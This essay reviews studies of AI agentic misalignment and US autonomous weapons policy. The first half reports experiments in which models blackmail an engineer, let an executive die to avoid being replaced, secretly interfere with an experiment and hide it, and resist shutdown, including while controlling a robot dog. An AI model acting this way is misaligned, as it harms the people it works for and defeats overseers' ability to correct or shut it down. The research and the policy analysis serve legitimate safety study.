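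In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study that tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario, in which a model working for a fictional company learned from internal emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

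In another scenario, closer to Hamilton's, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved a company executive's life. Most took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and said that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often models would harm someone in real work.

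Anthropic later concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training was almost entirely ordinary chat and included no examples of a model using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, probably including science fiction about rogue AI. Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the problem, which supports this explanation.

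The company also tried the obvious fix, which was to train a model on thousands of scenarios similar to the test. Examples of good behaviour alone cut the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. But Kutasov and colleagues warned that training so close to the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved more often than later models in very different situations. The 50-point penalty has the same weakness, since it stops only the attack that the trainers have seen, and the drone can still attack the tower.

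Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, considered the 2025 scenarios too artificial and wrote 35 more realistic ones, set in workplaces from hospitals to law firms. While doing routine tasks, a model came across a threat to itself or its work and an opportunity to respond harmfully. The researchers ran ten models through each scenario 25 times. The share of harmful responses ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model exceeded 1.3%. Another AI model graded the responses and sometimes mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, but its judgments of harm mostly matched a human expert's. The wide range suggests that this behaviour depends heavily on how developers build and train a model, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another.

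Some models also work against the people in charge without threatening anyone. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave models a role in a fictional research project that included an experiment they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Most other models interfered in some runs but told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so they warned against ranking models by these rates. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

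Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) describes an experiment with a real robot dog that patrolled a room under the control of a language model. When the model saw a person press a red button that would shut the dog down, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Telling the model to allow the shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. The model interfered with the means of control and left the person alone, as Hamilton's drone does when it attacks the tower.

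Researchers disagree about why models do this. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier Palisade test and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first. Clear instructions may not be enough for every model, though. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind's explanation makes the models seem less sinister, but it doesn't remove the danger to the operator in Hamilton's story, since that drone also has no wish to survive and is only trying to finish its task.

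None of these experiments tested a weapon, and their percentages cannot be used to estimate the risk from one. A targeting module that only steers a drone to a recognised target, like those in use in Ukraine, cannot learn that its operator's absence would help it. The experiments would be more relevant to a weapon whose software plans a whole mission and can choose targets along the way, especially if a language model did the planning.

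## Would US weapons policy have caught such a drone?

The revised Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023, four months before Hamilton's talk, so the drone story did not prompt it. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz told reporters that the revision was due because the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and this one dated from November 2012.

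These rules were in force when Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's review process would have caught the drone's fault. Whether he was right depends on which weapons the Pentagon reviews and what the reviewers look for.

### What the revision kept and changed

Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported on the day of its release. The revision kept the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment, and the armed services must still test hardware and software under realistic conditions. Some autonomous weapons still need senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research for the development decision and the under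 secretary for acquisition for fielding.

Most of the additions concern how to carry this out. The Department of Defense added a flowchart to determine whether a weapon needs senior review. It also set up a working group to support the reviewers, with members from the offices responsible for policy, law, testing and AI. And it included the five AI ethics principles it adopted in 2020, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" matters most for Hamilton's drone, because it means people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

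Unlike the 2012 version, the new text also distinguishes AI from autonomy, according to the national security site Lawfare. A weapon can select its own targets using fixed rules, without machine learning.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" does not occur in the directive, which has senior officials review autonomous weapons and would have no reason to do so if it ruled them out. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch the weapon. That reading is closer to the text, but it would also mean that a drone that flies off and chooses its own targets has a human in the loop.

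### Which rules would apply to Hamilton's drone

Hamilton's drone looks semi-autonomous if the operator has to approve each strike. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review unless they have a mode designed for autonomous operation.

But the drone gains from killing its operator only if it can fire without approval. The directive treats that ability differently depending on whether the designers allowed it on purpose or failed to prevent it.

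| How the drone works | Class under the directive | Senior review | Could it gain by removing the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks unless the operator vetoes the strike | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required | Yes |
| It needs approval, and a lock on the weapon enforces this | Semi-autonomous | Not required | No |
| It needs approval, but only its training enforces this | Semi-autonomous | Not required | Yes, if it scores for strikes nobody approved |

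Some operator-supervised weapons can also be exempt from senior review, but only if they attack equipment rather than people and are used to defend something, such as a base or a ship. A drone sent to hunt for SAM sites would not qualify.

The design in the bottom row is the troubling one, since it would escape senior review because of a safeguard that does not work. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This drone's designers intend exactly that, so it counts as semi-autonomous whatever it has learned to do. It could escape review without anyone acting in bad faith. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, but the working group advises on the question only when someone asks it to.

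The directive generally requires senior review for a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, even if its users plan to leave the autonomous mode off. An American attack drone with the two modes STM once advertised for the Kargu-2 could therefore not avoid review on the grounds that an operator would always approve its strikes.

A semi-autonomous drone would still have to pass the testing rules, which apply to both classes. They require "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed, and Hamilton's drone is a good example. Killing the operator or destroying the tower would also count as an "unintended engagement", which the directive defines as using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

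The rules do not explain how to find such behaviour. In this case it might not be difficult, because testers could watch the drone in the same simulation where it had learned its tactic. Software that misbehaves only in situations the testers did not think to set up would be harder to catch.

### What happens when the tower is gone

The 2012 version of the directive had a rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to make sure that a weapon with poor or no contact would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. A drone built to that rule would gain nothing by destroying the communication tower, because it still could not attack any SAM site that an authorised person had not chosen.

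The 2023 text does not contain this rule. It mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of things that can cause a weapon to fail. It still requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend, or else to end the attack or get further input from the operator. Reviewers could treat the need for approval as one of those limits, which would require the drone to stop when it lost contact. But the text does not state this explicitly, and a drone that can still reach a SAM site on time and inside its permitted area might appear to comply.

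The 2012 rule on lost contact suited Hamilton's drone better than the policy in force when he described it, because it required the design itself to prevent the attack, even if nobody meant the drone to behave that way. The rule had arguably become redundant for deliberate designs, since a weapon meant to keep choosing targets after it loses contact has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. But the review requirement does not help when nobody intended the behavior.

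### Was Shanahan right?

Shanahan's claim is strongest for a drone that attacks unless someone vetoes the strike. Before development, the three officials would have to confirm that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps failures to an acceptable level. They would almost certainly ask what the drone does when the operator goes silent before approving it. Before fielding, they would also have to confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

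Even then, the officials check that plans and results meet the directive's requirements but do not test the weapon themselves, so they would depend on testers to find the fault. A drone that needs an operator's approval, but has only its training to make it wait for that approval, would get no senior review. If Shanahan meant senior review, he is wrong about that design. If he meant everything a weapon goes through before it reaches a unit, including tests, he may well be right, though the directive alone cannot guarantee that the fault would be caught.

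The simulation would probably have needed no senior approval. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover "S&T", or science and technology, the Pentagon's term for early research. Formal development begins later, in most cases after a preliminary review of the design. A research team could therefore have trained Hamilton's drone without any of the three officials knowing. This would have done little harm, since a simulated drone cannot kill anyone, and Nathan Wood would say that a simulation is exactly where the fault ought to appear. But the team would have been responsible for catching the fault at this stage.

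### Criticism of the directive

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reviewed the new text with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. They objected that the Pentagon had still not explained what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who decides. This is a serious weakness because the whole policy rests on that standard. Under this text, one official could accept Hamilton's drone if an operator can veto its strikes, while another could insist on a lock that the drone cannot bypass.

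They also criticised the waiver. In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can excuse a weapon from senior review if any of the officials who conduct the review asks. A weapon that skips the review must still meet the testing rules, but an urgent need is likely to arise in wartime, when testers are under the most pressure to hurry.

Some of their objections concern the wording:

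- The 2012 text required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The revision cut this phrase and other references to control.
- The phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text. Human Rights Watch considers it weaker than "ensure", which the old text used about the same tests.
- "Shall" became "will". A Pentagon official put this down to the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".
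- The definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator". This changes little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The most interesting of these changes is the removal of "control." The Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the mental judgment. Hamilton's story illustrates the difference, because the operator's judgment is sound but the drone takes away the means of acting on it. The deleted phrase would not have helped, though, since it was about outsiders, such as hackers, taking over a weapon. The directive also still describes an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an attack, even when the weapon has failed.

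Defenders of the policy say it was meant as a procedure for examining weapons, not a list of forbidden ones. The directive tells officials when a weapon is autonomous enough to need extra scrutiny on top of the usual requirements. Lawfare says many people, both inside and outside the Pentagon, wrongly believe that it bans certain kinds of weapon. Horowitz has said that he and his colleagues drafted the text so that it could adapt to new technology. A policy that has to cover both missile defences and loitering munitions can hardly give one detailed rule for human involvement. But outsiders cannot easily tell when someone has broken an adaptable standard, so it matters a good deal whether they can see how the Pentagon applies it.

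Outsiders can see very little of how the policy is applied. In 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. The Congressional Research Service said that year that the United States was not known to be developing weapons of this kind, which would explain why none had needed review. When campaigners asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official replied, "I'm not able to comment on individual weapons systems." Human Rights Watch reports both officials' answers and asks for more openness, including about who decides that a weapon needs review.

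Shanahan's confidence in the review process is hard to check from outside, because there was no published case of a senior review finding or missing a dangerous fault. He may have known more than the public did. Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell it about waivers, but this will not reveal weapons that never needed one because someone had already classed them as semi-autonomous.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

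The policy came under new pressure in 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented.

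On 5 June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the aim was to keep up with rapidly changing technology. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update, so it is also unclear whether a new text would restore the rule on lost communications or change who needs senior review.

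Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter what considerations were going into the update, and had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him. He feared that the department would move too fast, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, worried that any policy might be out of date within six months. Horowitz was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

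Proposals also differ on what an update should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants to widen them to include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even when it is not part of a drone or missile. The 2023 directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and it allows a semi-autonomous weapon to suggest targets to its operator. A person could therefore approve a long series of targets chosen by software, the situation that worried Bode and Watts, without any part of the process needing senior review.

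On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the senior review into law. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as Liang reports, goes further than the directive in describing what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack. The weapon would also need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

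These requirements address Hamilton's scenario much more directly. Meeting them would still take careful engineering, because the fail-safe would have to end the attack even after the drone had destroyed the tower that relays its commands.

The draft would also set up a repository of incidents, including unintended behaviour and near misses. If it covered simulations, there would be an official record of any drone that killed its simulated operator, rather than only a colonel's account at a conference. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work as expected, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the detail to the department.

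The Senate text had not become law by mid-November 2026. The Senate bill stalled in July for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July and planned to attach a disputed voter identification measure before sending it to the Senate. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the separate spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the Senate defence bill by its number.

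The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons without waiting for Congress. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).
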